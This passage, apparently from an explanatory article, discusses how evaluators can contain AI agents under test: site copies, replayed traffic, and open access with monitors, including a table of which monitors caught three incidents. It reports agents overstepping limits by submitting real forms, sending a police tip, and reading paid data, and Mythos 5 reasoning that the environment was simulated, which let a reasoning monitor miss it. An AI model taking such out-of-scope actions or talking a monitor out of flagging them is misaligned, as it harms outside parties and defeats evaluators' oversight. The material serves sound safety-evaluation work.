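Anthropic would have learned just as much about Haiku 4.5's misunderstanding of the final button if the model had submitted its form to a working copy of the site. But the government form case shows that a copy doesn't protect anyone if the agent can still reach the original. Evaluators also have to block the live site and stop the run if the copy fails. Results on copies may not carry over to live sites, for instance if the model recognises that it is working on a copy.

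Replaying recorded traffic is safer but, like testing on saved pages, more limited. For the clerk's task, a recording could test whether the agent finds the price of €14.20, but if nobody placed an order during the original visit, the recording contains no reply to one.

Anthropic's replays of its incidents closely resemble this method. They start from a recorded transcript, and in experiments that last several turns, another model invents the later tool results. Researchers can change one sentence and rerun the same moment many times without contacting anyone. But they can only study situations that have already occurred, and Anthropic warns that the invented results don't perfectly reproduce the original environment.

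The remaining option is to leave internet access open and monitor the model. Under Anthropic's rules for partners, hacking tests run offline by default. If a test of an unreleased model needs internet access, it requires a joint decision on whether the evaluators can reliably detect and stop out-of-scope actions. Monitoring has to cover the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and check them against what the exercise permits.

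Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth:

| Monitor | What it would have caught |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions live | Reliable on these behaviours |
| The hacking filters of Claude Fable 5 | All three |
| The auto mode classifier from Claude Code | Two of three |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | All but the Mythos 5 incident |

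The last of these missed the worst case because the monitor accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. The auto mode classifier does not see the agent's explanations, in order to avoid this problem. A monitor that reads the reasoning can detect intentions that the actions don't reveal, so evaluators will probably want one, but they shouldn't let it overrule a monitor that looks only at where the traffic goes.

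In Anthropic's tests, its current safeguards also blocked every case from the October report. All these results come from incidents Anthropic already knew about, and they don't measure how well the monitors would handle a new kind of mistake or how many harmless runs they would interrupt.

Evaluators could also let an agent read live pages while a proxy redirects all its submissions to a copy of the site. The clerk's agent would then see today's price, but its order would reach only the copy. This would have stopped the police tip and the government form, but it would not have kept Mythos 5 from reading the data that others pay for.
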